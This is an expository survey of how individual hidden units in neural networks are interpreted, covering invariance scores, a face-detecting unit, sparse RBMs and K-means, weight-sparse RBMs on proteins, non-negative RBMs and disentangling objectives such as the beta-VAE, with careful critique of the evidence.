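A unit that detects faces should keep responding when a face moves or turns slightly. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) proposed a way to measure this invariance in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They count a unit as firing when its activation exceeds a threshold set for that unit. The global firing rate G is the share of all inputs on which the unit fires. For the local firing rate L, they take inputs that activate the unit almost maximally, transform each one gradually, for instance by rotating it, and measure how often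 the unit still fires. The invariance score is L/G.

Dividing by G matters because a unit that fires on every input has a local rate of 1 without detecting anything. That unit scores only 1, while a unit that fires on 1% of all inputs, but on 60% of the transformed versions of the inputs that activate it most strongly, scores 60. The score therefore increases with both selectivity and tolerance to transformations.

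Goodfellow and colleagues found that invariance grew only modestly with depth in stacks of autoencoders trained on natural images. Convolutional deep belief networks did substantially better, though their pooling units are insensitive to small shifts by design. A polysemantic unit can also score very well on invariance, for example if it responds to both faces and wheels from every angle.

The best-known unit of this period came from a much larger network. Le, Ranzato and colleagues, in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), trained a nine-layer sparse autoencoder on raw images, ten million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. Its cost function combined the reconstruction error with a penalty on groups of activations, similar to the one Luo and colleagues had used. The researchers then looked for a unit that could detect faces in a test set of 37,000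 images, about 35% of which showed one. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds and kept the most accurate. The results were:

| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network with random weights | 67.0% |
| Best of 100,000 filters drawn at random from the training images | 74.0% |
| Best unit in the trained network | 81.7% |

Using labels to pick the best of many units inflates the measured accuracy, but the researchers picked the best random filter in the same way, so this comparison is fair. The random filter achieved more than half of the trained unit's improvement over guessing. The trained unit had still learned something specific to faces. When the researchers removed images with faces from the training set and trained again, the best accuracy dropped to 72.5%, no better than the random filter.

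At 81.7% accuracy, the unit still misclassifies nearly one image in five. By the criteria set out at the start, it is selective, and "face" is a reasonable but incomplete name for it. These comparisons don't test whether the unit carries only one factor. They also all keep the sparsity term, so they test the trained network as a whole.

### How much of this comes from the images?

Natural photographs are full of edges, so perhaps any reasonable learning method would find them. K-means is a good test because it is so simple, and its cluster centres also look like edges when it is trained on natural image patches. It starts with a number of centres, assigns each patch to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats. It has no likelihood, reconstruction network or activation penalty. Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised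 Feature Learning*, compared K-means with sparse autoencoders and sparse RBMs, and argue that simple factors such as the number of hidden units may matter more for performance than the choice of algorithm.

Hu, Qi and Zhang, in *Hierarchical K-Means Algorithm for Modeling Visual Area V2 Neurons*, extended the comparison to the second layer. They changed K-means so that each patch belongs to its L nearest centres, which amounts to having L active hidden units. Both layers had 200 units, with three active per patch in the first and ten in the second. The first layer learned edges, and many units in the second resembled corners or junctions. On the angle test, the model's distributions were similar to those of the sparse RBM and the monkey recordings.

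Hu and colleagues showed that a model can learn edges and corners without an RBM or contrastive divergence, as long as few units are active. Their experiment can't show that sparsity is unnecessary, because ordinary K-means activates exactly one unit for each input, and they themselves call it an extremely sparse model.

They also found that more sparsity isn't always better. When they trained the two-layer sparse RBM themselves, a second-layer target of 0.02 produced units that looked much like the first layer's edges. Corners appeared when they raised the target to 0.04, and higher targets gave more complex patterns. This makes sense because a corner unit has to combine at least two edges, while a unit that is rarely allowed to be on can do well enough by copying one common edge. Lee and colleagues had used 0.05 for their second layer, so the agreement with V2 depended partly on the choice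 of target, which the principle of sparsity doesn't determine.

The preprocessing may also matter. In both the K-means and RBM experiments in *Modeling response properties of V2 neurons using a hierarchical K-means model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) first whitened the images and filtered out the finest detail. Most of the variation in a photograph is in large, smooth patches of light and dark. Whitening evens out the strength of coarse and fine patterns, which removes most of the correlation between pairs of pixels. The remaining structure involves many pixels at once, and in photographs it is largely edges. The researchers used the same preprocessing throughout, so the size of its contribution remains unknown.

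In their 2014 version of the angle test, a second-layer unit was either on or off during training. For the comparison with neurons, the researchers replaced this with a graded response, a constant minus the squared distance between the input and the unit's centre. Nearly every unit then responded to some degree to every angle, so the responses that matched the monkey data were not sparse, although the learning was.

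Two results suggest that the learned features depend on the method as well as the images. Olshausen and Field got no edges from principal component analysis, so not every method produces them. The share of corner units also differed, at 2% and 17%, between models trained on the same photographs. This second result is limited evidence because it comes from a single comparison in a footnote. Lee and colleagues also say that ordinary RBMs are sensitive to their settings, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. They think the match with V2 may be better evidence that contours and corners are basic to natural images than that the cortex works like a sparse RBM.

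Most of the evidence for strokes, edges and parts consists of pictures that the researchers judged by eye. In 2007, Lee and colleagues printed the patterns of all 400 first-layer and all 200 second-layer units, so readers can look for bad ones, but they printed the angle responses of only four units, which they describe as fairly typical. For deeper layers, the usual picture is a weighted sum of the patterns in the layer below. This leaves out the nonlinear steps in between, and a unit whose picture looks like a nose may also respond to other things. People are also quick to see a nose when they know that the network was trained on faces. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues tested whether viewers could tell the learned patterns from random combinations of the same edges.

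### Reading single units without a sparsity penalty

Two recent studies outside image recognition examined the hidden units of RBMs one at a time. Neither describes using a sparsity penalty, so they help indicate what units look like without one, but they don't show what a penalty would have changed.

Kobayashi and Watanabe trained an RBM with 2,048 hidden units on keyboard pieces by J. S. Bach. They cut the pieces into windows of two measures and turned each window into a piano roll, a black-and-white image with time on the horizontal axis and pitch on the vertical one. By analogy with pen strokes, they hoped to find units for chords or short phrases. For each hidden unit j, they computed how much the probability of every note i changes when that unit alone is on:

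Δᵢⱼ = σ(aᵢ + wᵢⱼ) − σ(aᵢ)

The patterns identified in the RBM's hidden units lasted about a sixteenth note. They included no recognisable chords and hardly any phrases. Yet music generated from the same RBM with a modified sampling rule did contain chords, including an E major triad followed by B major, so the model presumably stores chords in combinations of units.

The researchers looked at all the units and printed the first one, so they can't have picked a flattering example. But they searched by eye, without scoring the patterns against a list of chords. Their measure can also miss a unit's real effect on a note. Suppose a rare note has a bias of −5. A weight of +2 makes the odds of that note about seven times higher, but raises its probability only from 0.007 to 0.047. That change of 0.04 is just below the 0.05 cut-off they used to highlight notes. The result is fair evidence that this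 RBM has no obvious chord units, but weaker evidence that it has none at all.

The RBM was unlikely to learn a unit for major triads at any pitch, because in a fully connected RBM the same chord at another pitch is a different set of pixels. To check this, the researchers shifted two of the pieces up or down in pitch. In the hidden layer, one piece was on average less similar to its own copy shifted by a semitone than to the shifted copy of the other piece. The raw piano rolls showed the same pattern, so the hidden layer had apparently preserved absolute pitch.

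Mummaneni and Sajjan (2026), in *Hidden Unit Interpretability in RBM Quantum States*, went further and removed units. Their visible units are spins, which one can picture as small magnets pointing up (+1) or down (−1), arranged in a ring. In the lowest-energy state, neighbours tend to point in opposite directions. The RBM assigns to each arrangement s of the spins the value

ψ(s) = exp(Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ) × Πⱼ 2cosh(bⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼsᵢ)

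and the probability of an arrangement is proportional to the square of ψ. Training adjusts the weights to lower the energy of the ring, without any data. Each hidden unit contributes one factor to the product, so removing a unit simply means deleting its factor. If its weights are all near zero, the factor is about the same for every arrangement and deleting it changes nothing.

In a network with eight hidden units modelling a ring of four spins, removing one unit caused an energy error of more than 50% and eliminated the alternating pattern. That unit's weights had a correlation of 0.735 with a perfect alternation of plus and minus. The researchers take this as a sign that the unit specializes in the alternating order.

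The removal test is stronger than anything in the music study. The correlation is much less convincing, because each unit has only four weights. The correlation between four weights drawn at random from a normal distribution and a fixed alternating pattern is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Among eight random units, about two would have a correlation of at least 0.735 in either direction, and about three would pass the threshold of 0.6 that the researchers treat as significant. The critical unit also had larger weights than the other high-scoring unit, and removing a unit with large weights can make the energy much worse, whatever their pattern. Shuffling the unit's weights among the spins, with their sizes unchanged, could show whether the pattern or the size matters, if the resulting energy were compared with the energy when the unit is missing. The study describes no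 such control.

In larger rings, of 8 to 20 spins, Mummaneni and Sajjan called a unit important if removing it changed the energy or the correlations between spins by more than 30%. The share of important units fell as the rings grew. When they deleted all the unimportant units at once, the energy was off by just 2.4% with 16 spins in the example they give, but by 28% with 8 spins, 49% with 12 and 114% with 20. Units that seem dispensable one at a time can evidently matter a great deal as a group. Similarly, in the rings of four and eight spins, no hidden unit could reproduce the alternating order on its own.

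## Does it help to make the weights sparse instead?

A penalty on activity limits how often a hidden unit is on, but the unit can still have sizeable weights to every pixel. Weight sparsity gives each hidden unit clearly non-zero weights to only a few visible units, which makes it easy to draw and describe. Tubiana and colleagues argue that in an RBM, sparse weights have the further benefit of making the activity sparse without any target for it.

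### The penalty and the hidden unit

Their simulated proteins have N = 27 positions with q = 20 possible amino acids at each. A hidden unit j has a separate weight for every amino acid at every position, 540 in all. If Sⱼ is the sum of the absolute values of these weights, training maximizes the log-likelihood minus

λ₁²/(2Nq) × Σⱼ Sⱼ²

The penalty pushes each weight of unit j towards zero with a strength proportional to Sⱼ, however small the weight is. A penalty on squared weights pushes less strongly as a weight shrinks, so it leaves many small weights instead of a few large ones.

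The usual way to make weights zero is an L1 penalty, which adds up their absolute values and so pushes every weight toward zero equally hard. Tubiana and Monasson (2016), in *Emergence of Compositional Representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, tried it on handwritten digits and found that it hardly affected some hidden units but cut others off from the image completely. Penalizing the square of each unit's sum, S, keeps the units more alike, because a unit with S = 20 is pushed ten times as hard as one with S = 2.

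Tubiana and colleagues also use a more flexible hidden unit, the double rectified linear unit (double ReLU). It can take any real value h, and the energy it adds is

U(h) = ½γ₊h₊² + θ₊h₊ + ½γ₋h₋² + θ₋h₋

where h₊ is h if h is positive and 0 otherwise, and h₋ is the same for negative values. Training learns the four constants separately for each unit. When θ₊ is above θ₋, the most likely value of the unit is 0 for any input between the two thresholds. For an input I above θ₊ it is (I − θ₊)/γ₊, and the negative side works in the same way. With thresholds at 1 and −1 and both γ at 0.1, for example, inputs of 0.5, 1.5 and −1.5 give values of 0, 5 and −5. When θ₊ is below θ₋, the unit switches abruptly between negative and positive values, much like a binary unit. Equal constants on both sides give the quadratic unit, whose weights one can rotate freely.

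The two signs explain how a single protein unit could represent both "positive at 3, negative at 26" and the reverse. This flexibility means the reader has to look at each unit's response curve as well as its weights. The RBM in *Interpretable Machine Learning of Amino Acid Patterns in Proteins* instead has hidden units that can only be +1 or −1, because a finite number of hidden states makes the weights easier to interpret.

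### From sparse weights to sparse activity

To see how the weights affect the activity, Tubiana and colleagues expand the probability of the hidden values in a simple case with two hidden units, visible units that are +1 or −1, and no visible biases. Leaving out two smaller terms, the result is

log P(h₁, h₂) ≈ constant + Σⱼ [−½hⱼ² − θ|hⱼ| + ½(Σᵢwᵢⱼ²)hⱼ² − (1/12)(Σᵢwᵢⱼ⁴)hⱼ⁴] + (Σᵢwᵢ₁wᵢ₂)h₁h₂ − ½(Σᵢwᵢ₁²wᵢ₂²)h₁²h₂²

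The term with Σᵢwᵢⱼ² represents self-excitation. An active hidden unit pulls its visible units into its own pattern, and they in turn excite it. This makes large values of h likely if the weights are large enough to overcome the penalty ½h². A positive threshold θ suppresses small values, and the term in h⁴ keeps h from growing without limit.

The last term is cross-inhibition, which makes it less likely that both hidden units are strongly active. It arises because a visible unit can't go beyond +1 or −1. Once one hidden unit has fixed the visible unit's value, a second one pushing the same way has little effect. Only visible units connected to both hidden units contribute to this term, so it depends on how much the hidden units' connections overlap.

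Let p now be the fraction of a unit's weights that are not near zero, rather than the target activation. In an image of 784 pixels with p = 0.1, each hidden unit connects to about 78 pixels, and two units with randomly placed connections share about eight. With p = 1, they share all 784. Self-inhibition is proportional to p and cross-inhibition to p², so making the weights sparser weakens cross-inhibition more than self-inhibition. If all the non-zero weights have the same size and random signs, the ratio of the cross-inhibition coefficient to the self-inhibition coefficient is 6p. With the thresholds at zero, the formula then favours two strongly active units over one if this ratio is below 2, which means p is below one third. That figure is only a rough guide because the expansion holds for small activations, but it shows why dense weights tend to leave only one unit strongly active, while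 sparse weights let several be active together.

### Three phases of a random RBM

Tubiana and Monasson analyze large activations with methods from statistical physics. In their model, each weight is random: +1/√N or −1/√N with probability p/2 each, and otherwise zero, where N is the number of visible units. The hidden units are ReLUs, so their activations can't be negative. When N is very large and the weights are strong enough to leave little randomness in the visible layer, the RBM can be in one of three phases, which correspond to the prototypical, intricate and compositional representations.

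In the ferromagnetic phase, one hidden unit receives an input of order √N and the others receive inputs of order 1, which a moderate threshold can suppress. The visible layer then copies the pattern of the strongly driven unit's weights. The spin-glass phase occurs when there are too many hidden units relative to visible units and the thresholds are too low. Every hidden unit then receives a weak, noisy input.

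The compositional phase requires a small p, together with thresholds high enough to silence the noise from the remaining units. The number of strongly active hidden units is then

L ≈ ℓ/p

where ℓ is a constant that minimizes the energy. One can think of this as coverage. If each unit connects to a tenth of the image, it takes about ten units to reach every pixel once. Halving p doubles the number of active units, but they remain a small part of a large hidden layer.

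Tubiana and Monasson checked the theory on an RBM with 400 ReLU hidden units trained on handwritten digits. To avoid choosing a cut-off for "strongly active", they computed (Σh³)²/Σh⁶, which equals the number of active units when they are equally active. Weak activity hardly affects the result, so two units at 10 and a hundred at 1 give 2.2. When the trained network generated a digit, about 20 units were strongly active, each with weights resembling an elementary stroke, and about 240 were completely inactive. They then varied p with weight penalties, and the number of active units followed 1/p closely.

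The 400-unit network had no sparsity penalty, yet p fell to about 0.1 as it learned. On the simulated proteins, however, the weights did not become sparse without a penalty, and the representation was intricate. Tubiana and colleagues warn that the random-weight analysis shows only that sparse weights are sufficient for a compositional phase, not that an RBM trained on data made of parts will find sparse weights by itself.

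### Counting true contacts

The simulated proteins allow a stricter test than looking at pictures of weights, because the interactions are known. A sequence's energy in a given fold is the sum of the interactions between amino acids that touch, and the 36,000 training sequences all strongly favor one of the 103,406 possible folds. If the hidden units reflect these interactions, then when a unit has large weights at two positions, the amino acids at those positions should touch.

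Tubiana and colleagues trained several models with 100 hidden units each and tuned the penalties so that the weights were about equally sparse. Sparse principal component analysis (PCA) reconstructs the sequence from features with few non-zero weights. The sparse noisy autoencoder is trained to reconstruct a sequence from a copy in which random amino acids replace 20% of the originals. In the sparse VAE, the penalty applies only to the decoder's weights. The researchers counted a position as part of a unit if its total absolute weight was more than half that of the unit's strongest position, then checked all units with two or three such positions against the fold.

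| Model | Pair units that match the fold | Triplet units that match the fold |
|---|---|---|
| RBM | 47 of 49 | 16 of 18 |
| Sparse VAE, linear encoder | 8 of 8 | 5 of 6 |
| Sparse VAE, nonlinear encoder | 6 of 6 | 2 of 4 |
| Sparse noisy autoencoder | 20 of 29 | 7 of 19 |
| Sparse PCA | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |

The fold has 28 contacts among 351 pairs of positions, so a pair chosen at random would match a contact about 8% of the time. Even sparse PCA does far better than chance. For the RBM, 96% of all pair units match a contact, not just 96% of a few selected examples.

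With 47 matching units for 28 contacts, some units must describe the same contact. For example, two units focus on positions 3 and 26. One distinguishes the two arrangements of opposite charges, and the other separates charged from water-repelling amino acids. A unit therefore represents a way of making a contact rather than the contact itself. The count also leaves out the 33 RBM units that don't focus on two or three positions, including the five-position unit for charges. That unit partly reflects the competing fold, and a "wrong" pair could in principle reflect it too.

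Tubiana and colleagues attribute the worse results of the autoencoder and sparse PCA, whose weights were equally sparse, to the demand for exact reconstruction. Both models have to compress 540 input values into 100 hidden units, so they group positions in whatever way saves space. Such a group may follow some correlations in the data without reflecting an interaction. Ordinary PCA, for example, uses a whole feature for position 24, which varies between two amino acids more or less independently of the rest of the sequence. An RBM can handle this variation with the visible biases, and Tubiana and colleagues never found a hidden unit that focused on a single position.

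Some of their other results support this explanation. Adding noise to the autoencoder's input, which makes exact copying less useful, improved it slightly. The VAE's decoder gives probabilities for each amino acid instead of a single answer, and its units matched the fold about as reliably as the RBM's. But only about 20 of the VAE's units had any real connection to the sequence, and neither adding units nor changing the training algorithm raised this number.

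The likely cause is the VAE's assumption that its hidden units are independent and normally distributed. Real constraints on the protein are correlated, so with a simple decoder and sparse weights, the units can't both represent them and satisfy the assumption. Training penalizes departures from the assumption, and a disconnected unit avoids this penalty. An RBM makes no such assumption, and the double ReLU can adapt to distributions with one, two or three peaks.

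The comparison doesn't settle whether sparse weights work better than sparse activity. Tubiana and colleagues trained a sparse dictionary, which penalizes activity much as Olshausen and Field did, and matched its number of active features to the RBM's. The dictionary also produced features for single positions, but they left it out of the count. They consider three ingredients necessary: sparse weights, a probabilistic link between the data and the hidden units, and a flexible distribution for the hidden units. The count supports the last two more directly than the first, because every model counted had sparse weights.

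### What the penalty costs, and how many units to train

As the penalty gets stronger, the likelihood of the training sequences falls. The likelihood of sequences held back from training declines only slightly at first, even as more weights become zero. It then drops abruptly, because the remaining weights can no longer represent all the important interactions. Tubiana and colleagues set the penalty at the point where this drop begins, which for these proteins was λ₁² = 0.025.

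The flat stretch before the bend suggests that many different sets of weights fit the data almost equally well and that the penalty selects a readable one. Not every data set has this flat stretch. If the data consist of clusters around a few prototypes, a hidden unit that stores a whole prototype needs weights at every position, and removing most of them makes the fit much worse. Tubiana and colleagues regard the small loss of fit for the proteins as evidence that these data are made of parts. Because the loss of fit helps show how the data are structured, anyone using this method should report it alongside the units.

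The size of the hidden layer also matters. With the same penalty and a single hidden unit, the weights extended over the whole protein and resembled the first principal component. As the number of units rose, each one covered fewer positions, until the typical unit in a layer of about 100 linked just two, the minimum for a constraint between positions. Above 100, the additional units essentially duplicated existing ones. Counting duplicates once, the number of strongly active units levelled off at about 12 per sequence, which suggests that this number is a property of the data. With quadratic units and no penalty, the number of strongly active units kept growing with the layer and reached about 50.

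Duplicate units are easy to interpret, but they make removing single units a less reliable test. Comparing the weights of all pairs of units, as Tubiana and colleagues did, would reveal the duplicates before that test.

### Natural proteins

Tubiana, Cocco and Monasson (2019), in *Learning protein constitutive motifs from sequence data*, applied the method to 20 protein families, nearly all natural. One is the Kunitz domain, a part of many proteins that typically blocks protein-cutting enzymes such as trypsin. They trained 100 hidden units on 8,062 of its sequences, each 53 positions long. One unit had large weights at positions 45 and 49, which touch. It distinguished sequences with opposite charges at these positions from sequences that make the contact in another way. Another unit covered the loop that binds to the enzyme and had large weights for two amino acids at position 12. Other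 researchers had found in laboratory experiments that replacing one of these amino acids there destroyed a domain's ability to block enzymes.

The best test of a unit's meaning came from the WW domain, a short protein domain that binds to other proteins. One hidden unit seemed, from the sequences that activated it, to separate domains that bind type I targets from most others. Its weights imply that mutations at positions 21 and 26 should weaken this binding, that a certain mutation at position 24 should strengthen it, and that position 12 should not matter. Published experiments agree with all four predictions. This is stronger evidence than recognising a familiar pattern, because the weights could easily have had the wrong sign at one of these positions.

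Some units don't represent reusable parts. One Kunitz unit had weights scattered over the sequence, and the sequences that activated it most were close relatives from a single protein, Bikunin. This unit comes close to a prototype. Tubiana and colleagues found that units reflecting evolutionary relatedness generally had less sparse weights than the others. Contacts can also depend on a protein's shape. The protein Hsp70 switches between two shapes, and the positions with large weights in one hidden unit are neighbours in only one of them.

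The study doesn't show what share of the units are as clear as these. The researchers published all the weights for the Kunitz and WW domains, but they chose which to discuss partly by how sparse they were and how they compared with the literature. A unit that matched known biology was therefore more likely to appear in the main text. They say the biological meaning of some features remains unclear.

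They also say openly that they favoured readability. For the WW domain, held-out sequences were most probable with λ₁² = 0.03, but most positions still had non-zero weights at that setting. They used 0.25 instead, which made the weights much sparser and lowered the likelihood only slightly. Predictions of which positions touch also got worse as the penalty increased, so predicting contacts calls for a weaker penalty than interpreting the units does.

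Tubiana and colleagues also used the interpreted units to design sequences. By fixing two Kunitz units, they generated sequences that lack one of the usual chemical bridges and have the Bikunin pattern, a combination absent from the natural sequences. The RBM gives these sequences probabilities comparable to those of natural ones. The study didn't include laboratory experiments to test whether they would work as proteins.

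### Non-negative weights

Another way to get parts is to discourage negative weights. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Nonnegative Restricted Boltzmann Machines for Parts-based Representations Discovery and Predictive Model Stabilization*, subtract

(α/2) Σ w², summed over the negative weights only

from the log-likelihood. Positive weights incur no penalty at all, so it may seem odd that many weights end up near zero. The reason is that pixels are never negative either, so each connected pixel can only raise a hidden unit's input. If the unit's bias and typical activation stay the same and some weights grow, other weights have to shrink, and they stop near zero because the penalty keeps them from going further. Hidden units compete in the same way to explain each pixel.

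On photographs of faces, an ordinary RBM learned features that covered the whole face, while the non-negative RBM learned features confined to parts such as the eyes, nose or mouth. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such parts are easier to understand because they combine only by addition. A doctor, for example, may find it natural that a risk factor either contributes to a disease or plays no role. In the non-negative RBM, units that aren't needed to model the data tend to lose their weights or stay permanently off, so the number of remaining units roughly indicates how many are needed. With the penalty of Tubiana and colleagues, surplus units became duplicates instead.

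A drawback of the non-negative RBM is that no pixel can count as evidence against a feature. For instance, a unit for a thin vertical stroke can't have negative weights on either side of the stroke, so it responds just as strongly to a solid black patch. For the proteins, the two arrangements of charges at positions 3 and 26 would need two non-negative units, whereas one double ReLU unit with weights of both signs is enough.

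### When a good fit hides the wrong interactions

The lattice proteins favour the RBM in one respect, because their energy comes from pairs of amino acids (although competition between folds adds some more complicated dependencies). Recent work by di Sarra and Roudi (2026), in *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, looks at what happens when the data depend on three or more variables at once. They rewrite the RBM's distribution over visible units that are 0 or 1 as

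log P(v) = constant + Σ Iᵢvᵢ + Σ Iᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ + Σ Iᵢⱼₖvᵢvⱼvₖ + …

Here Iᵢⱼₖ is an extra contribution that appears only when units i, j and k are all on. The weights and the type of hidden unit together determine all these numbers. Linear hidden units, for example, produce no terms involving more than two units.

With random, normally distributed weights, interactions from step (binary) and ReLU units nearly always weaken as more variables are involved. With exponential units, whose average activity is e raised to their input, interactions can strengthen, because each additional variable multiplies the average interaction by the mean of e^w − 1, where w is a weight. This factor exceeds 1 when the weights are large or vary a lot.

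To see whether training overcomes this tendency, di Sarra and Roudi trained small RBMs on three visible units with a single three-way interaction. When the initial weights were weak, every type of hidden unit learned a distribution in which the three visible units were almost independent. The fit still looked good, with an error of about 2% of the true distribution's entropy. The error can be this small because a model of independent units with the correct averages is already close to the true distribution. If the interaction has strength 1, for example, all three units are on about 28% of the time, and the independent model gives about 20%. Its probabilities for the other seven combinations are closer to the true values.

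Weights that represent the three-way interaction do exist, but training didn't reach them. When di Sarra and Roudi started with large weights and eight hidden units, exponential units recovered the interaction much better, while step and ReLU units still did not. The networks were tiny and had no sparsity penalty, and they didn't include double ReLUs, so we can't conclude much about the protein units directly from this result. But it shows that a high likelihood is not evidence that the hidden units have captured the true interactions. Tubiana and colleagues could rule out this problem for pairs only because they knew the fold.

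### Data with other kinds of structure

Weight sparsity suits proteins because many of their constraints involve two or three positions. The penalty ignores the order of positions, so they can be far apart in the sequence, as with positions 3 and 26, which are nearly at opposite ends of the chain. Musical chords should suit the method too, since each consists of a handful of notes and so involves few visible units. Kobayashi and Watanabe found no chord units in their RBM, and retraining it with a weight penalty would be a simple way to test whether the penalty helps.

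Sparse weights are a poor fit for factors that affect the whole input. A change in lighting alters every pixel in a photograph, so a unit for lighting needs weights across the whole image. A strong sparsity penalty would remove that unit or split its role among many units, each covering one region. Those units might each be easy to name, but none would represent the lighting. The evidence therefore supports weight sparsity as a way to find parts, but gives no reason to expect it to separate factors that affect the whole input.

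Weight sparsity also relies on single visible units having a clear meaning. "Positions 3 and 26" is informative because each position is a place in a molecule. If the inputs are another network's activations, a single activation may have no clear meaning, so a hidden unit connected to only a few of them isn't necessarily easier to understand.

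## How do training objectives push different factors into different units?

Rarely active units and sparse weights don't suit factors that affect a whole image, such as lighting. Disentangling objectives usually train the hidden units to vary independently of each other over the data instead. The hope is that if lighting and pose vary independently in the world, a layer with independent units will have one unit for each.

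### Early attempts with Boltzmann machines

Tomczak (2015), in *Learning Informative Features from Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, added two penalties to RBM training. One of them is meant to keep the hidden units uncorrelated:

½‖WᵀW − I‖²

Each entry of WᵀW is the dot product of two units' weight vectors. The penalty is zero when every weight vector has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. Perpendicular weights are only a proxy for uncorrelated units. If one unit connects to the left half of a photograph and another to the right half, their weight vectors are perpendicular, but both units may respond to bright light and so be active together. The penalty also cannot reach zero when there are more units than pixels. As an alternative, Tomczak penalized the error after using the weights to encode and decode an image.

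The other penalty favors high entropy in a unit given each image, which is highest when the unit is on with probability ½. It comes from the theory of binary codes, where a bit is most informative if it is on for half of the inputs. But a unit that is on with probability ½ for every image carries no information about any of them, so the likelihood has to counteract this penalty for the unit to be useful.

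On handwritten digits, with 500 hidden units, the entropy penalty and the reconstruction error together cut the classification error from 3.25% to 2.46%, compared with 2.56% for a sparse RBM. The combination raised the average number of active units from 37 to 65, so decorrelating the units reduced sparsity here. Tomczak did not test whether each unit represents a single factor.

Desjardins, Courville and Bengio (2012), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling*, changed the model itself. In an ordinary RBM, each active hidden unit adds its own pattern to the input of the visible layer. Colour and position don't add up like that, because a colour has to be the colour of something somewhere. In their model, two groups of binary units, g and h, multiply. Leaving out some scaling variables, one block of units contributes

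f Σᵢⱼ gᵢhⱼWᵢⱼ

to the image, where f is a further unit that switches the whole block on or off. The pattern Wᵢⱼ appears only if gᵢ and hⱼ are both on. With five units in each group, ten units control 25 patterns. The price is that the hidden units are no longer independent given the image, so the algorithm has to approximate their probabilities.

The researchers first tried this on tiny images with crosses at up to five positions. All the crosses in an image shared one of eight colours. With three g units and five h units, the model learned a binary code for the colour in g and the positions in h. An ordinary RBM with 15 hidden units could learn similar patterns, but nothing would stop it from mixing colours within an image. The test favoured the model because the number of units matched the data, with three binary g units for eight colours and five h units for five positions.

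On photographs of faces, Desjardins and colleagues looked at the weights in blocks of 5 × 5 and reported that one group of units followed the emotion, while the other was more closely tied to the person. When they then used about 5,000 patterns to classify seven emotions, blocks of 3 × 3 reached 77.4% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a model without multiplied groups. The 5 × 5 blocks, the size whose weights they had inspected, reached only 73.3%. With about 3,000 patterns, the 3 × 3 blocks and the plain model tied. So multiplying groups of units clearly separates factors when the designer knows how they combine, but the evidence from faces is much weaker.

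### What it costs to use a unit

A variational autoencoder doesn't need a plan of the factors. For each image x, the encoder gives every hidden unit j a mean μⱼ and a noise level σⱼ. The program draws the unit's value zⱼ from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and the decoder has to reconstruct the image from these noisy values. Training maximizes

E[log p(x|z)] − β Σⱼ ½(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1)

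The first term measures reconstruction, as the log-probability that the decoder gives to the image. The sum is the KL divergence between the units' distributions for this image and a fixed prior, the standard normal distribution. A unit adds nothing to the sum if its mean is 0 and its noise level is 1 for every image, but such a unit carries no information about the image.

With β = 1, this objective is that of the ordinary VAE. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017) proposed β > 1 in *β-VAE*. They start from the problem of reconstructing the data as well as possible while keeping the divergence below a limit, and β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. They hypothesized that when the hidden layer has limited capacity, the most efficient code for data made from independent factors gives each factor its own unit.

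One can work out what a single unit costs. Suppose that its values have variance 1 over the whole data set and that its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise then accounts for 0.01 of the variance and the means for 0.99. The average cost is

½(0.99 + 0.01 − log 0.01 − 1) ≈ 2.3 nats

where a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. At β = 4, the cost is 9.2. Training will use the unit at this precision only if doing so cuts the reconstruction loss by more.

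A unit with noise σ and a total variance of 1 adds a penalty of β log(1/σ), so noisier units are penalized less. Suppose the decoder is linear, its reconstruction loss is half the squared error, and a factor contributes a total variance of V to the pixels. A unit that carries this factor with noise σ reduces the reconstruction loss by V(1 − σ²)/2. If V is greater than β, the total loss is lowest at σ² = β/V. Otherwise, using the unit doesn't lower the total loss at any noise level.

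Suppose one factor has V = 100 and another has V = 4. At β = 1, the stronger factor gets a unit with σ = 0.1. The weaker one gets a unit with σ = 0.5, which adds 0.69 nats to the KL term and reduces the reconstruction loss by 1.5. At β = 4, the stronger factor still has a unit, now with σ = 0.2, but the hidden layer no longer encodes the weaker one.

"Weak" here means only that the factor changes few pixels. In photographs, for example, whether someone's eyes are open matters a great deal to a viewer but changes only a small patch of the image. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) shows a β-VAE trained on dSprites, a collection of simple drawn shapes of known position, size and orientation. The model uses three units, for horizontal position, vertical position and size, and does not encode orientation. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) likewise describes β as reducing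 the capacity of the hidden layer.

Higgins and colleagues noted that a high β can remove fine detail from the reconstructions. They used β = 5 for images of chairs, 20 for computer-generated faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. With β = 1, the unit for the direction of a celebrity's head also changed the emotion, the glasses and the apparent gender, while β = 250 isolated the direction much better. The best value depends on the data and the network, and they suggest finding it by using some labels or looking at the results. A person's idea of a good unit can therefore influence the model through the choice of β, even when training uses no labels.

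### Three parts of the penalty

A larger β makes all information about the image more expensive, whether or not the units overlap. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, separate these effects. Let q(z) be the distribution of the hidden units over the whole data set. The KL divergence from the objective, averaged over the images, equals

I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ))

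The mutual information I(x; z) measures how much information the units carry about which image the encoder received. The middle term, the total correlation, measures how far the units' joint distribution is from the product of their individual distributions. The per-unit terms measure how far each unit's distribution is from the prior.

*Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) gives the total correlation of normally distributed units as half the logarithm of the ratio of the product of their variances to the determinant of their covariance matrix. The table uses this formula for units with variance 1 and noise of 0.1, as before. Their per-unit terms are zero, and two units that carry the same factor have a correlation of 0.99.

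| Units in use | Mutual information | Total correlation | Penalty if β = 4 multiplies everything | Penalty if β = 4 multiplies only total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit | 2.30 | 0 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Two units, same factor | 2.65 | 1.96 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
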